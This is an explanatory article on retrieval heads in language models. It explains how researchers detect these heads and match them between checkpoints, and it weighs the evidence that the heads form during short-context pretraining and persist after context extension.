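# Whether retrieval heads appear during short-context pretraining and persist when context is extended

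## What are retrieval heads, and how is a model's context extended?

Retrieval heads are attention heads in a language model that find a passage earlier in the input and copy it into the output. Attention heads are small parallel units that carry information from earlier text to the current position, and only a few per cent of them are retrieval heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. Developers train most language models on short stretches of text, a few thousand words at a time, and later extend the models to handle longer inputs. According to Wu and colleagues, the retrieval heads exist before this extension, and the same heads do the retrieving after it.

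### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors using attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Llama 2 7B, a common model in this research, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Researchers identify a head by its layer and its index within that layer, so head 16-19 is head 19 of layer 16.

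If every word and the full stop are one token each, the text "Maria lent me her drill. On Friday I gave it back to" has thirteen tokens, and the model has to predict the fourteenth. At the last position, "to", a head computes a query, a vector that encodes what sort of earlier token would be useful there. For each of the thirteen positions, it also computes a key, a label to match against the query, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The head multiplies the query with each key, number by number, then adds up the products and scales the sum to give each token a score.

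The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. If "Maria" has a score of 4 and the other twelve tokens have a score of 0 (invented numbers), "Maria" receives a weight of about 0.82 and each of the others about 0.015. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight, so here it consists mostly of the value from "Maria". The model adds this output to the vector at "to". If the value identifies the word, the head copies the name by shifting the prediction towards "Maria".

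A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. Training sets the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the model computes the attention weights anew for each text. A head can therefore learn a way of matching queries to keys, which is why the same head can copy a name, a number or a phrase that never occurred in the training data.

### The needle test

The needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test, is the usual way to check whether a model can retrieve. The tester hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long text about something else and then asks the model for it. In Wu and colleagues' example, the needle is a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, which is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out. The tester then asks what the best thing to do in the city is. Testers vary the length of the text and the needle's depth in it.

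The test works only if the model can get the answer from the needle alone, so the surrounding text must not contain the answer and the model must not have learned it in training. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the model could not answer their questions from prior knowledge. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used a stricter needle, a "secret passphrase" of five random letters and digits hidden in old public-domain books. A program generates a new passphrase for every test, so no model can have seen it before.

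A retrieval head can be identified by where it attends as the model generates the answer one token at a time. When the model produces "sandwich", the head's largest attention weight falls on the word "sandwich" in the needle, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens back. At the next step, the largest weight moves to the next word of the needle. *DySCO* (2026), which presents a method that uses such heads to generate text from long inputs, also defines them by concentrated attention on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is generating. Not every retrieval head follows the whole needle. One may respond only to the part about the sandwich and another only to the part about the park.

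A head might attend to the needle in this way without contributing to the answer, so researchers also mask chosen heads, or switch them off, to see which abilities the model loses. When Wu and colleagues masked the retrieval heads, the model still wrote fluent sentences, but it recommended things that weren't in the needle, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Retrieval heads and induction heads

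Retrieval heads resemble induction heads, an earlier discovery that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If a token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely, and then "on the mat".

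Two heads in different layers produce this effect together. The first, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the token after it, so the vector at "sat" contains information about "cat". The second, the induction head, is in a later layer. At the second "cat", its query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next token. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and its output must make that token more likely. Because the tokens are random, a head can use only the repetition to predict what comes next.

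Induction heads and retrieval heads both copy, but an induction head does so in response to a repetition, while a retrieval head copies the span that answers a question, possibly from very far away. Bayram makes this distinction and adds that the two sets of heads need not be the same. Wu and colleagues also note that the settings differ. They examined models of roughly 6 to 34 billion parameters on question answering, whereas the earlier work dealt mostly with models below one billion.

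Retrieval heads and induction heads are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition. The question about San Francisco repeats several words of the needle, and once the answer has begun with "eat a", an ordinary induction head would also supply "sandwich". A needle test can thus pick up heads that do little more than continue patterns. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes induction heads that copy token by token from those that copy whole words, and a model without the token-level heads paraphrases text that it would otherwise repeat verbatim. Evidence about when induction heads form therefore cannot simply substitute for evidence about when retrieval heads form.

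### Why models learn on short sequences first

Developers train models on short sequences first mainly because attention takes much more compute on long ones. A head compares the query at each position with the keys of all positions up to it. In standard attention, the number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the sequence length, as *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, explains. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, one head makes about 8.4 million comparisons. For 131,072 tokens, which is 32 times as long, it makes about 8.6 billion, roughly a thousand times as many. Attention thus takes about 32 times as much compute per token of training text. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives this reason for leaving long sequences to the final stages of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary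 text.

The developers of BERT, an early and influential language model, trained it on short sequences before longer ones to save time. *Shortformer* (2020) later trained models in the same order, ending with sequences of 3,072 tokens. This took less time than using the full length throughout and often gave better predictions.

The imbalance has since grown. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how developers format pretraining text, reports that models consume over 95% of their pretraining tokens at lengths of 8,192 or less. It also gives figures for Olmo 3 7B, a model with openly released training data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) describe two other recent cases.

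| Model | Tokens at the short length | Tokens at longer lengths | Share at longer lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.03 trillion at 8,192 | 50 billion at 65,536 | 0.8% |
| Instella-MoE | 7.2 trillion at 4,096 | about 214 billion at 65,536 | 2.9% |
| A.X K2 | 7.8 trillion at 4,096 | about 360 billion at 32K and 128K | 4.4% |

A short-context model has never had to copy anything across more than a few thousand tokens during training. The distance is often even shorter, because developers usually build each sequence in the main training phase by packing in several short documents or cutting a long one to fit.

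### How developers extend the context

Context extension normally has two parts, and developers start by adjusting the position encoding. Comparing queries and keys does not by itself account for word order, so a model needs a way to represent each token's position. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each query and key by angles that depend on the position. A constant called the RoPE base sets the speed of rotation, with a larger base giving slower rotation. Bayram calls raising the base the standard lever for longer contexts. SK Telecom raised the base of A.X K2 from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Liu and colleagues raised the base of Instella-MoE to 8,000,000 and added YaRN, a method that rescales the rotations further.

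Training on longer sequences does not seem to remove the need to adjust the base. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares several ways of extending a model's context from 8,192 tokens. The version that kept the original base was also trained on longer text, but its performance collapsed on inputs beyond 32K tokens.

The second part is long-context continual pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting the next token but on longer sequences. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, call continual pretraining the dominant approach to extending context. Some developers go directly to the target length, as Liu and colleagues did with 65,536 tokens. Others increase the length in steps. Apertus 1.5, an open model, went from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the number of sequences per batch was halved each time the sequence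 length doubled, which kept the number of tokens per update constant. Llama 3 took six steps and about 800 billion training tokens. Meta moved to the next length only after the model had recovered its scores on short inputs and perfectly solved needle tests, the same tests that reveal retrieval heads, up to the current length.

The training text changes as well. Documents of the right length can be scarce, and the Apertus developers partly made up for the shortage with synthetic tasks, including some with artificial needles. Liu and colleagues blocked attention between separate documents in the same sequence, so only long documents could provide long-range connections.

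None of this protects particular heads, because ordinary continual pretraining can update every head's matrices. The updates tend to be smaller than before. For A.X K2, the peak learning rate, which controls their size, fell to about a third of its pretraining value at 32K and a tenth at 128K. For Instella-MoE, it fell only by half. A head that retrieved before the extension may well still retrieve afterward, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

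### Two claims

Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads "intrinsic" to the base model, a description that covers two claims. The first is that a model trained only on short sequences already contains retrieval heads. Testing this takes one checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before its context was extended. The second is that the same heads still perform retrieval after the extension. To test that, a researcher needs checkpoints from before and after the extension and has to match their heads by layer and index. Ideally, the researcher would also mask the heads in both checkpoints to see whether the model still depends on them.

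If retrieval heads appear during short-context pretraining, long-context training only needs to teach the model to use them over greater distances. Whether they persist when context is extended affects whether a list of retrieval heads from one checkpoint is reliable for the next. This matters for methods such as Ma and Okazaki's, which improves a model by contrasting its answers with those it gives when its retrieval heads are masked.

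If retrieval heads did not appear during short-context pretraining, the short-context checkpoint would have few or none, even on needle tests that fit within its original context length, and new ones would appear during the extension. Few heads, if any, could then persist. If retrieval heads did appear during pretraining but did not persist, both checkpoints would have them, perhaps even the same number, but in different places, because the extension had moved the function from some heads to others.

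Such a shift between heads is plausible. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads' abilities back to training examples, reports that some induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model weakened while others grew stronger. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) favours the opposite view, that pretraining largely settles which heads retrieve and later training amplifies them.

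All the old heads may also stay while new ones join them. The old heads would then persist, but the full set of retrieval heads would no longer be the same. Counting retrieval heads is not enough to distinguish this outcome from a complete change of heads, so *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports both the count at each stage and the number of heads common to both stages.

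## How are retrieval heads detected and matched between models?

Whether retrieval heads seem to persist depends on how a researcher detects them in each checkpoint and compares the two lists. Different detectors can pick out largely different heads in the same model, and the conclusion about a given pair of checkpoints can reverse depending on how the researcher measures similarity.

### The retrieval score

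Most studies start from the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues. They run a needle test and record the attention weights of every head at each step of the answer. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so chance plays no part in what it writes. A head counts as having copied a token if two conditions hold:

1. The token that the model generates occurs in the needle.
2. The head's largest attention weight at that step falls on the same token, at its position inside the needle.

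It isn't enough for the largest weight to fall on the same word elsewhere in the text, or on a neighbouring word of the needle. The score for one test is

retrieval score = |*g*| / |*k*|

where *g* is the set of needle tokens that the head copied, *k* is the needle, and the bars stand for the number of tokens.

Suppose the needle is "The spare key is under the third blue flower pot", with one token per word, and the model repeats the whole sentence. As the model writes each word of "third blue flower pot", a head's largest attention weight is on the same word in the needle. For the other six words, it is on the first token of the input. The head has copied 4 of 10 tokens, so it scores 0.4.

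Wu and colleagues average this score over about 600 tests per model, which combine three sets of needle, question and surrounding text with 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 needle depths. A head counts as a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. If the head in the example scores 0.4 in 180 of the 600 tests and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.12, so it just qualifies.

Wu and colleagues describe the threshold as copying in at least 10% of the test cases, but the formula doesn't quite measure that, since a head that copies one token in ten in every test also averages 0.1. To separate such cases, they report a second measure, activation frequency, which is the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It is 0.3 for the head in the example and 1 for the head that copies in every test.

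The ranking of the top heads by average score fluctuates over the first tests and then stabilises, and raising the number of needles from 10 to 100 made no difference to the results for Mistral 7B. The choice of threshold is less clear-cut. Across the models that Wu and colleagues examined, 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly 0, 25% to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. The 0.1 threshold therefore separates the retrieval heads from a much larger group that copies occasionally.

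The score also depends on what the model writes. If the model doesn't reproduce the needle, every head scores zero, even one that might have retrieved it under other conditions. Wu and colleagues found that when the models invented an answer, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the input. A short-context checkpoint could therefore appear to have few retrieval heads only because the test inputs were too long for it.

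### Other detectors

Bayram uses an approximation that takes less compute, the argmax proxy ("argmax" means the position of the largest value). The model processes the text and the question once, without generating an answer, and Bayram measures each head's attention at the position just before the answer would begin. A head's score is the share of tests in which its largest attention weight at that position falls anywhere on the needle. The attended token doesn't have to match the next token, so heads can score well by attending to the needle without copying from it. The proxy can also miss a head that becomes active only later in the answer.

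As a check, Bayram also computes a teacher-forced copy score. Teacher forcing means feeding the model the correct answer token by token, regardless of what it would have written. The score measures attention from these answer tokens back to the needle. Like the original retrieval score, it covers the whole answer, but a wrong answer from the model can't lower it.

A third approach drops copying altogether. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that the original score overlooks heads that find relevant text for a paraphrase or an inference. They measure attention from the question to the passages that contain the evidence:

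query-focused score = (sum of attention weights from question tokens to evidence tokens) / (number of question tokens)

A head's score is the total attention weight that the question's tokens place on the evidence, divided by the number of tokens in the question. If a question has eight tokens and their weights on the evidence add up to 2.4, the head scores 0.3. To calculate the score, a researcher needs to know which passages hold the evidence but doesn't need an answer to the question. Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over 70 questions about long chat histories and selected the highest-scoring heads, which they call QRHeads.

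### How far the detectors disagree

Bayram compared the top heads under the argmax proxy with the same number of top heads under the copy score. The Jaccard index of the two sets (the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one) was 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B. For example, two lists of 60 heads with an index of 0.22 have about 22 heads in common, or 36% of each list.

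The table converts the published comparisons to this more intuitive share. For contrast, the last three rows compare two runs of the same detector that differ in the questions used or in the numerical precision of the model's weights.

| What differs between the two lists | Model | Share of either list found on both | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax proxy or copy score | Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | Bayram |
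| Argmax proxy or copy score | OLMo-2-7B | 64% | Bayram |
| Argmax proxy or copy score, shorter lists | Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | Bayram |
| Argmax proxy or copy score, shorter lists | Mistral 7B | 53% | Bayram |
| Retrieval score or query-focused score, top 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Retrieval score or query-focused score, top 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Query-focused score, different questions, top 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 80–83% | Zhang and colleagues |
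| Query-focused score, different questions, top 64 | Qwen2.5-7B | 78–89% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Argmax proxy, 8-bit or 16-bit weights | OLMo-2-7B | about 97% | Bayram |

Switching detectors therefore changes the list of retrieval heads much more than rerunning the same detector does. A study that used different detectors before and after context extension could find that most retrieval heads had moved even if the model had not changed.

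Masking the heads on each list gives some idea of which list is better. When Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 QRHeads in Llama 3.1 8B, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 heads by the original score did much less damage, even though that score is computed from needle tests and the QRHeads were selected using chat histories. Part of the advantage comes from the scoring rule, since the query-focused score still selected heads that were better at finding relevant passages when it was applied to the same needle tests.

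Bayram's results for Mistral 7B favour the copy score over the argmax proxy. Bayram disabled the eighth of the dimensions most sensitive to long distances in half of the heads on each list. Accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to zero with the copy-score list, but by only about 20 percentage points with the argmax list. Doing the same to unlisted heads in the same layers also hurt retrieval for the argmax list, but had no effect for the copy-score list, so some of the heads that the argmax proxy left out were probably doing retrieval. These are single runs on one model, but they suggest that the argmax proxy can miss important heads.

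The weaker lists still contain heads that matter for retrieval. Masking the 87 heads that the argmax proxy found in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. A model probably has more heads that contribute to retrieval than any one detector lists, and each detector tends to find a different subset of them.

### What counts as the same head

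Matching heads by layer and index works between a checkpoint and its context-extended version because continual pretraining starts from the checkpoint's weights. Each head keeps the same layer and index, even if training changes what it does.

Head indices don't correspond between separately trained models. A layer adds together the contributions of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping heads 3 and 19 in a layer, together with all their matrices, would leave the model's output exactly the same. (In models whose heads share keys and values in groups, the swap has to keep those groups intact.) Training doesn't favour either index for retrieval, and which one becomes a retrieval head depends on the model's random initial weights.

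Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the retrieval scores of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but correlations above 0.8 between related models. They attribute the low correlations between model families to different pretraining methods, but the arbitrary order of heads would be enough to produce them. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points should also show a correlation close to zero, or slightly above if retrieval heads tend to form in the same layers. A low correlation between unrelated models is therefore useful only as a baseline for comparing related ones, not as evidence that the unrelated models retrieve differently.

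For the same reason, *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* matches heads only within a training run. It trains each of its smaller models from scratch three times, makes a separate before-and-after comparison for each run, and averages the three counts of shared heads.

### Correlation over all heads

One way to compare two related checkpoints is to correlate their retrieval scores over all heads. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. The difference matters because most heads have very low scores. Wu and colleagues call their coefficients Spearman in one place and Pearson in another, which makes the results harder to interpret.

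Spearman's coefficient gives every head's rank the same importance, so the many heads that don't retrieve can outweigh the few that do. Take a model with 1,024 heads, all with different scores, and let the top 30 swap places with the next 30. Every former top head drops by 30 ranks, and every replacement rises by 30. The other 964 heads stay where they were. Spearman's coefficient is one minus six times the sum of the squared rank changes, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1), where *n* is the number of heads:

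1 − 6 × (60 × 30²) / (1,024 × (1,024² − 1)) ≈ 0.9997

The correlation is almost perfect, yet the two top-30 lists have no head in common.

Spearman's coefficient can also be low when two models have the same retrieval heads. If the top 30 heads keep their ranks and the other 994 change places at random, it falls to about 0.09. Having many tied scores is another problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of heads score exactly zero, and Bayram considers a rank correlation meaningless there.

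Pearson's coefficient gives more weight to the strongest heads. If the average score is 0.02, a head that scores 0.9 in both checkpoints adds about 77 times as much to the numerator as one that scores 0.12 in both. A few strong, stable heads can keep the coefficient high even if many weaker retrieval heads change.

### Overlap of the top heads

Counting the heads that appear in both top-30 lists avoids this problem, since the heads that never retrieve no longer count. To interpret the result, one needs to know how many heads two lists would share by chance. Each head on a random list of 30 has a probability of 30/1,024 of also being on a second random list. On average, the two lists therefore share

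30 × 30 / 1,024 ≈ 0.9 heads.

If every head is equally likely to be on a list, two random lists would share five or more heads only slightly more than once in a thousand comparisons. If retrieval heads could form in only 10 of the 32 layers, two random lists would share 2.8 heads on average.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* reports both overlap and Spearman's coefficient for a model with 1,024 heads. Over the first 20 billion tokens of long-context training, 24 of the top 30 heads remained in the top 30, and the coefficient was 0.73. Three later comparisons each gave an overlap of 28, with coefficients between 0.88 and 0.92. All the overlaps are far above chance. The changes in the coefficient show that ranks kept shifting even while the overlap stayed constant, though not necessarily among the heads that retrieve.

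Even an unchanged model is unlikely to give a full overlap of 30, because heads close to the cut-off can drop out through small differences between tests, as the table's comparisons with different questions show. Ideally, a researcher would detect heads twice in the same checkpoint, using different tests, and take the overlap between the two lists as the upper limit.

### Share of earlier heads retained

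A third measure is the share of heads that passed the threshold before extension and still pass it afterwards. In one configuration in *Head Dimension Matters*, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7, and all 4 earlier heads were among the 7. The share retained is 100%, but the Jaccard index is 57% because it also counts the 3 new heads.

Only 96 heads in these models can attend to the whole input, so the chance level differs from the earlier example. Random lists of 4 and 7 heads drawn from these 96 would share about 0.3 heads on average, so retaining all four is strong evidence of persistence, despite the small numbers.

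The share of earlier retrieval heads that stay on a later list is less informative when the later list is long. Bayram's detector identifies between 300 and 449 of OLMo-2's 1,024 heads as retrieval heads in most late pretraining checkpoints. A random list of that size would include, on average, 29% to 44% of the heads on any earlier list.

A fixed threshold can also make new retrieval heads seem to appear when existing ones grow stronger. Suppose five heads score 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.2 and 0.4, and training raises every score by half, to 0.105, 0.12, 0.135, 0.3 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, the number of retrieval heads goes from two to five, although the ranking is unchanged and the scores before and after correlate perfectly. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics*, the number of heads above 0.1 rose together with the average score of the heads already above it.

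Real models have plenty of heads just below the threshold, so a rise in the number of retrieval heads could mean that new heads have started retrieving or that weak retrieval heads have become slightly stronger. Telling these apart requires the earlier scores of the newly counted heads. A rise from 0.09 to 0.11 is a small change, while a rise from 0 to 0.5 would mean that a head had taken on a new function.

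Small changes in the number of retrieval heads detected may come from the choice of test samples rather than from training. Bayram ran the argmax proxy on the same Llama 2 7B checkpoint with three random selections of test samples and found 42, 36 and 33 heads.

### Masking

The most direct test of persistence would be to identify the retrieval heads in the short-context checkpoint and mask the same heads in the extended model. If the extended model then fails needle-in-a-haystack tests, while masking an equal number of random heads does little harm, the original heads are still necessary for retrieval.

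A weak effect is harder to interpret, because other heads may make up for the loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking all 58 heads on Bayram's list lowered accuracy only from 100% to 58%. The number of heads matters as well. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bayram disabled the dimensions most sensitive to long distances in different numbers of heads:

| Heads affected, out of 101 detected | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
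|---|---|
| 30 | 4.5 |
| 51 | 58.5 |
| 101 | 97.5 |

Someone who stopped at 30 heads might have concluded that these dimensions hardly mattered. The same problem arises when context extension increases the number of retrieval heads. Masking the short-context list then affects a smaller share of the extended model's retrieval heads, so accuracy may stay high even if every head on the list works as it did before.

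## What did the first study find in models trained on short contexts?

The claim that retrieval heads exist before context extension grew out of a study of training data. In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that a model mostly learns to use information anywhere in its input during ordinary pretraining, even if it never sees more than 4,096 tokens at once, and that a little further training makes this ability work on much longer inputs. Yao Fu and Hao Peng, who worked on that study, soon joined Wu to look for the ability in individual attention heads. Wu and colleagues released their study in April 2024 and presented a revised version as a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

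### A small amount of training was enough

Fu and colleagues took Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, changed its RoPE base and continued pretraining on sequences of about 80,000 tokens. They used 5 billion tokens for this, while other developers, who had treated long-context ability as a new skill, had used around 400 billion to teach it. Fu and colleagues ran needle tests on texts of up to 128,000 tokens after different amounts of training.

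After 500 million tokens, the model already found most needles in texts of up to 80,000 tokens. After 5 billion, it also did well on texts of 80,000 to 128,000 tokens, which were longer than any training sequence. After 10 billion, its performance on these longest texts began to decline. The training data consisted of ordinary web pages, books, code and articles, with no retrieval exercises. Fu and colleagues took these results as a sign that the model could already retrieve and only needed to extend this ability to longer distances.

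The speed of the improvement supports them, since 500 million tokens are at most about 200 updates of the model's weights. But it isn't proof, because a model might also build a new retrieval mechanism quickly, and the results of a needle test would look the same either way.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on sequences of the same length but with different mixtures of text. In one mixture, about 30% of the data came from documents longer than 4,096 tokens, as in the original dataset, and in the other they raised that share to about 70%. Both copies predicted ordinary text about equally well, but the copy trained on less long text did badly on needle tests. The model still needed to train on enough long documents before it could use whatever it had learned in pretraining over long distances.

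These experiments measured how well the whole model retrieved information. With Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, researchers could test whether the same heads performed retrieval before and after the context was extended.

### The models in the comparison

Wu and colleagues compared four base models with other models of the same family. The table lists all seven pairs, with the correlation between the two models' retrieval scores where the study reports one. Fu and colleagues had trained the 80K version of Llama 2 7B.

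| Base model | Related model | Main difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B 80K | Longer context | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B 64K | Larger model, longer context | Not reported |
| Yi 6B | Yi 6B 200K | Longer context | Not reported |
| Yi 6B | Yi 34B 200K | Larger model, longer context | Not reported |
| Qwen1.5 14B | Qwen1.5 14B Chat | Training for conversation | 0.87 |
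| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Training to follow instructions | Not reported |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Mixtral 8x7B | Several feed-forward networks per layer | 0.91 |

Wu and colleagues also mapped each model's retrieval scores by layer and head. The base models' maps look much like those of their variants, but the maps cover the same three pairs as the correlations.

Only one of these three pairs tests context extension. The two larger models with longer contexts couldn't have provided another test, because they have more heads than their base models and the heads don't match one to one. Yi 6B and its 200K version could have provided one, but Wu and colleagues don't report the correlation between them, although they scored the 200K version and used it in other experiments. Llama 2 7B, with a 4,096-token context, is also the only short-context model in the correlation matrix.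 The other two base models, Qwen1.5 14B and Mistral 7B v0.2, both handle about 32,000 tokens.

The Qwen and Mixtral pairs show that other kinds of further training can leave retrieval scores largely unchanged. Mixtral's exact relationship to Mistral 7B is uncertain. In the April 2024 version, Wu and colleagues say that Mixtral derives from Mistral 7B v0.2, "presumably" by copying its weights, but in the text of the conference version they name v0.1. Either way, the two models almost certainly share trained weights, because separately trained models wouldn't normally have their strongest heads in the same places.

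The twelve correlations between models from different families range from −0.022 to 0.044. The arbitrary order of heads predicts values this low. If someone shuffled the heads of a model with 1,024 of them and compared the scores before and after, the correlation would average about zero, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(1,024 − 1) ≈ 0.031.

All twelve values are within 1.5 standard deviations of zero. The 0.84 is far outside that range, so the scores of Llama 2 7B and its 80K version can't have matched by chance.

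### Masking heads in the extended model

Wu and colleagues tested whether the heads contribute to the answer by masking them in the 80K model and running needle tests on texts of up to 100,000 tokens. The model scored 63.6 with the 20 highest-scoring retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were masked.

The model still retrieved a good deal without its top 20 heads because about 13 other retrieval heads were still active. About 3.2% of its 1,024 heads, or 33, score above the 0.1 threshold. Wu and colleagues found that a model with only some of its retrieval heads masked often gives part of the needle and leaves out the rest. When they masked 50 heads, the score fell below 50 in all three models they tested this way (the 80K model, Mixtral and Yi 6B 200K).

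The masking results are good evidence that retrieval heads matter in models with long contexts. They don't show the same for a short-context model, because Wu and colleagues didn't mask any heads in Llama 2 7B before its context was extended. The only evidence for that model is its attention patterns. Wu and colleagues also didn't mask the base model's retrieval heads in the extended model.

Some of the study's results for "Llama 2 7B" also come from the 80K version. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues report that 12 retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B are active regardless of the needle and the surrounding text, but they counted these heads in the 80K model.

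### What a correlation of 0.84 means

Wu and colleagues infer from the correlation that "the same set of heads" performs retrieval after the extension. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variance in one model's scores unexplained by the other's, since 1 − 0.84² ≈ 0.29. It is the lowest of the three within-family correlations, so scores changed more with context extension than with chat training, at least in these models.

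The unexplained part could come from small changes in many heads or from the replacement of some heads by others. To see how much replacement is possible, one needs an idea of how the scores are distributed. The study's code repository, which a software catalogue reproduces as Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), lists the top ten scores of the 80K model:

0.94, 0.92, 0.80, 0.62, 0.61, 0.56, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42, 0.40

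Another 23 or so heads score between 0.1 and 0.4, and about 70% of all heads score zero. If each of the 23 scored 0.2 and each of the remaining 274 heads with a score above zero scored 0.03, the top ten heads, 1% of the total, would account for about 80% of the variance. The values 0.2 and 0.03 are invented, but they fit the reported ranges. The next table shows how Pearson's coefficient changes if some of the retrieval heads exchange scores with heads that score zero.

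| Heads replaced | Retrieval heads in common, out of 33 | Pearson's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 weaker retrieval heads | 10 | 0.82 |
| The top ten retrieval heads | 23 | 0.16 |

The coefficient stays close to the reported value if the top ten heads stay the same, even when 70% of the retrieval heads are different. It falls sharply if the top ten change, even when most retrieval heads remain. A Pearson coefficient of 0.84 is therefore strong evidence that most of the strongest heads persisted, but it provides very little evidence about the weaker ones. It is also compatible with all 33 heads passing the threshold in both models, with some scoring higher or lower than before.

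The coefficient is probably Pearson's, because the April 2024 version mentions no other. If it is Spearman's, the result is weaker evidence about the strongest retrieval heads.

Wu and colleagues vary in how much they claim. In the introduction to the April 2024 version, they write that later models use the same retrieval heads as the base model. In the conference version, they write that further training does not modify the "core" retrieval heads. The narrower wording fits the correlation better, though that version's abstract still refers to the same set of heads.

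### How did they test the 4K model?

Wu and colleagues describe one detection procedure for all models, with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens. This is a problem for Llama 2 7B before its extension, because models generally do badly on inputs longer than their training sequences. Jin, Han and colleagues point this out in *LLM Maybe LongLM*, though they believe models have an underlying ability to handle such inputs.

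If the 20 lengths are evenly spaced, only the first two, 1,000 and about 3,600 tokens, fit within 4,096. A head that copied every token of the needle at these two lengths, and nothing at the other 18, would average

(2 × 1 + 18 × 0) / 20 = 0.1.

A retrieval head must score above 0.1, so even this perfect head would not qualify. Head 16-19, the strongest in the 80K model, would average 0.094 if it performed as well as usual on the short texts and failed on the rest. Llama 2 7B would then have no retrieval heads by the study's definition, yet Wu and colleagues' map shows some. The study doesn't say which of three explanations is correct: they tested the base model on shorter texts, they adjusted its position encoding, or the model could copy from texts well beyond its training length.

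The instructions in the code repository don't settle the matter, because they give no separate setting for a 4K model and the only Llama model they link to is the 80K version. The standard command runs the detector on texts of up to 50,000 tokens. For users who are short of time or lack a large enough GPU, the instructions suggest stopping at 5,000, on the grounds that a few samples are enough to find some of the strongest heads.

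Other researchers have since used the shorter range. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025), for example, describes 600 tests on texts of up to 5,000 tokens, a limit that saved memory. It sets the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.5 rather than 0.1. Only six heads in the 80K model would pass the higher threshold. Even this 5,000-token limit is slightly too long for Llama 2 7B.

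Pearson's coefficient doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If failures on long texts cut every head's average to a tenth, the correlation with the 80K model would stay the same. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that any head in the base model passes the threshold. But in practice, the failures would leave fewer useful tests and make the base model's averages less precise, so the correlation of 0.84 might understate how similar the heads are.

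Testing the base model only on short texts would avoid these failures, but the two models would then differ in test length as well as training. Length has some effect on which heads a detector finds. Bayram counted 81 to 95 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B and 58 to 64 in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the set of text lengths used. A fair comparison would test both Llama models on the same texts of under 4,096 tokens, then test the 80K model again on longer ones to see whether the same heads still rank highest.

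### How far the result extends

The study makes a good case that Llama 2 7B had heads with the attention pattern of retrieval heads before its context was extended. The correlation of 0.84 would be hard to explain if the strongest heads had formed during the extension. But the evidence comes from one short-context model at the end of its pretraining, and it doesn't show when the heads appeared or whether the model depended on them before the extension.

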